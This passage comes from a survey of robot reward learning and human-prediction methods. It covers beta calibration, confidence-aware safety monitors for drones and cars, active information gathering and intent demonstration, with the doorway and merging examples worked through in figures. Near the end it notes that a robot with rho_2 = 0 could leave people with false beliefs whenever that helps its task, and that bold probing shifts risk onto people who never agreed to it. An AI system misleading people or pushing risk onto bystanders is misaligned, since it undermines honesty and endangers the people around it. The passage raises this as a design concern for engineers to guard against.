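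The same effect appeared in a simulated merge with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward function they had, so the robot could identify it hardly better than by guessing. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake. Seeing this gave the robot about as much information as ruling out two of the four reward functions.

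The benefit depends on knowing how people go wrong. When the robot treated biased planners as Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a shortsighted person may walk to a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away, and the robot concludes that she prefers the small one. The robot often did much better when it knew the kind of bias but not its strength. However, some of the damage may have come from a poor choice of $\beta$, which Chan and colleagues set at 10.

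*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* explains why a robot that sets $\beta$ too high interprets a person's slips as preferences. If she never makes mistakes, her true reward fits her choices best whatever $\beta$ the robot assumes. If she does make mistakes, the true reward looks exponentially less likely as $\beta$ rises. With two options, a slip that lowers her reward by 2 units has a probability of 12% at $\beta = 1$ and 0.25% at $\beta = 3$. The finding that the Boltzmann model tolerates any $\beta$ is consistent with this danger because it assumes unlimited data, which would show that the slip was rare.

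The remedy is to measure $\beta$. The researchers tell a person what to pursue, watch her choices, and find the $\beta$ that makes those choices most probable. The robot then uses that value when it doesn't know what she wants. In simulations, this helped with shortsighted people but not with overoptimistic ones, whose errors no single $\beta$ could describe.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* also reports a trial in which seven people steered through a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. Measuring $\beta$ improved what the robot learned from their steering but made little difference for the comparisons, which people got nearly right. The gain was largest when the robot could choose which kind of question to ask. The sample was very small, and pedestrians in a corridor won't stop for a calibration session.

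### Lowering confidence when predictions fail

A robot can also watch for signs that its model doesn't fit the person in front of it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, built this into a small drone that flies around a walking person. They reinterpreted $\beta$ as the robot's confidence in its own model:

1. Predict the person's next step with the Boltzmann formula, assuming that she wants to reach a known place by the most direct route.
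2. Compare the prediction with what she does, and update the probabilities of about ten values of $\beta$ by Bayes' rule. Let old observations gradually lose their influence.
3. Predict where she could be over the next few moments. A low $\beta$ spreads the prediction over a wider area.
4. Choose the most efficient path with at most a 1% chance of collision, leaving a margin for wind and for the drone's own steering errors.

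If the person swerves around spilled coffee that the drone's model doesn't include, the drone's confidence in its predictions of her movement drops and it gives her more room, without needing to find out why she swerved.

The doorway robot could use the same method. Suppose its model implies that waiting is 3 units better for someone than going. It then expects her to go 5% of the time if $\beta = 1$ and 50% of the time if $\beta = 0$. If it starts out 90% sure that $\beta = 1$, it gives a 9% chance that she will go. That rises to 29% after she goes once and to 47% after she goes twice, so the robot starts to wait. But she and the robot might collide each of those two times, whereas the drone gets a new measurement at every step and can react before contact.

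The method makes a robot less sure of a wrong prediction but doesn't give it the right one. If she goes 97% of the time, this robot will never predict more than a 50% chance that she goes. Caution also slows the robot, because allowing for more possible actions leaves it fewer open paths.

Fisac and colleagues assumed that the person ignores the drone. A car that makes this assumption may never merge, because it doesn't expect anyone to make room. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, therefore allowed the human driver either to lead, expecting the robot to adapt, or to follow. Their safety monitor takes over the steering when a crash is imminent:

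1. Work out how the driver would move in each role, given her reward function.
2. Update the probability of each combination of role and $\beta$ from her recent driving.
3. Discard the movements that now look very unlikely, and note the strongest braking, acceleration and steering among the rest.
4. Compute the unsafe set, which contains every situation from which the robot couldn't be sure of avoiding a crash if the driver moved within those limits.

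When the driver behaves as predicted, the unsafe set shrinks and the robot can merge. When she doesn't, $\beta$ falls and the robot again guards against everything she could physically do. On recorded traffic, the monitor was less cautious than one that always assumes the worst. But a driver who has been predictable so far can still do something the robot has ruled out, so the robot gains some of its speed by accepting a weaker safety guarantee.

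Both methods predict people from a reward function, but the safeguard also works without one. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies it to Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts movement without inferring rewards. Lowering confidence is therefore useful on all four accounts of human behaviour, whether a prediction fails because the person's wants have changed, they hold a mistaken belief or they are following an unfamiliar custom. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) tracks the person's goal as well as $\beta$, and lets both change over time.

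*AToM* (2025) tested a related mobile robot at a real doorway. Ten people each walked through 20 times while the robot predicted their movements and adapted. One participant always went first after round 5. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11 but gave way after round 15. The robot moved more efficiently whenever a person became consistent, and there were no collisions. The two people settled into opposite patterns with the same robot, which fits the convention view, although they may also have wanted different things.

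### Acting to find out what a person wants

Waiting for surprises can take a long time, and some differences between people never show while the robot behaves as usual. In 2016 Sadigh and colleagues, whose driver model later did so badly on German motorways, proposed that a robot should choose movements partly for what they reveal. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025), which takes up the idea for groups, describes their method as planning the path that yields the most information about a person's driving style. The robot does this in a loop:

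1. Start with a probability for each style, such as aggressive or defensive.
2. For each path the robot could take, predict how a driver of each style would respond.
3. Choose the path whose expected responses differ most informatively between the styles.
4. Follow it briefly, update the probabilities from what the driver does, and plan again.

The doorway test that separated the hurried altruist from the unhurried selfish person was an experiment of this kind. When the robot went 10% of the time instead of half, the altruist went 94% of the time and the selfish person 60%. If the robot starts out considering the two equally likely, it becomes 61% sure that the person is the altruist if she goes, and 87% sure that she is the selfish one if she waits.

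The experiment raises the robot's average loss from about 1.4 units per meeting to about 2.3, because the robot now waits so often. The extra loss is worthwhile only if the result will change what the robot does later, for example after engineers armour it. A bolder experiment, such as edging towards another car to see whether it brakes, could save the robot time but shifts some of the risk to someone who never agreed to take part.

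This safeguard depends more than the last on a correct account of people. A driver who brakes when a robot edges closer may be considerate, or she may think the robot hasn't seen her. The robot will interpret her braking as whichever of these its model includes. A version without rewards could use styles learned from recordings, but only if the recordings show how people respond to probing. If the convention view is right, a robot that keeps probing might even change the custom it is trying to learn.

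### Showing people what the robot will do

A robot can also make itself easier to read. Its movements can correct people's beliefs, as the lit sign did at the doorway. Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations*, gave an agent with a goal $\theta^*$ the following cost to minimise at each step:

$$\bar c_t = \rho_1\, c_t(x_t, u_t; \theta^*) + \rho_2\, \lVert \hat\theta_t - \theta^* \rVert^2$$

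The first term is the ordinary cost of the task, which depends on the state $x_t$ and everyone's actions $u_t$. The second is the error in the partner's estimate $\hat\theta_t$ of the goal, and the weights $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ set the balance. The method works as follows:

1. For each possible goal, compute how both sides would act if everyone knew it.
2. Assume that the partner compares the agent's action with the one she expected, and shifts her estimate to reduce the difference.
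3. Plan the agent's movements, taking into account how each will change both the physical situation and the partner's estimate.

In one test, two robot arms had to lift a pot by opposite handles, and only one arm knew which handle it would take. With more weight on $\rho_2$, that arm exaggerated its movement towards its handle, and the other arm worked out the plan sooner. Li and colleagues proved that in simple games of this kind, with suitable learning rules, the partner's error can shrink by at least a fixed fraction at every step. However, an exaggerated path is less direct, and the extra movement is wasted if the partner already understands.

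With $\rho_2 = 0$, the agent influences its partner's beliefs only when that helps with the task. Li and colleagues proved that it can then sometimes do better than if the partner had known its goal from the start. In a simulated furniture-moving task, the partner learned one of the goals more slowly than with an agent that didn't try to teach, because the table was already close to the right angle and correcting her wasn't worth the effort. A robot designed this way could leave people with false beliefs about it whenever that helped with its task. Engineers can discourage this by raising $\rho_2$, which makes the robot accept worse task performance to keep people informed.

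This safeguard works by changing people's beliefs, so of the four accounts it depends most on the view that people reason differently. It also requires knowing how those beliefs change, and Li and colleagues assumed that the agent knows its partner's initial estimate and learning rule. Their tests give little evidence about whether people would understand an exaggerating robot, because apart from the two arms, the tasks had a human pilot, furniture mover or driver demonstrating a goal to a machine.

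Researchers have since designed trials in which people have to understand the robot. In *CoRI* (2025), 16 people each completed 18 trials with a robot that described its upcoming movements in its own words, used a fixed phrase or stayed silent. They rated how confident they were in predicting its next action. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), people watched ten short videos of a robot signalling near pedestrians, chose what it would do next, and rated their confidence and trust. Recording both predictions and confidence matters because a person who confidently mispredicts the robot's next move may be in more danger than one who hesitates. But the viewers had nothing at stake and could not affect what the robot did.

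*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) had 30 people interact directly with a merging robot car, using a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant faced the car 20 times in a row under each of three controllers, long enough for their expectations to change. The trial compared trust and comfort when the robot favoured being transparent, favoured influencing the driver, or switched between the two. The researchers left out a fourth controller because it had performed the same as one of the others in simulation. That may have been a mistake, since the Overcooked agents scored alike with simulated partners but very differently with people.
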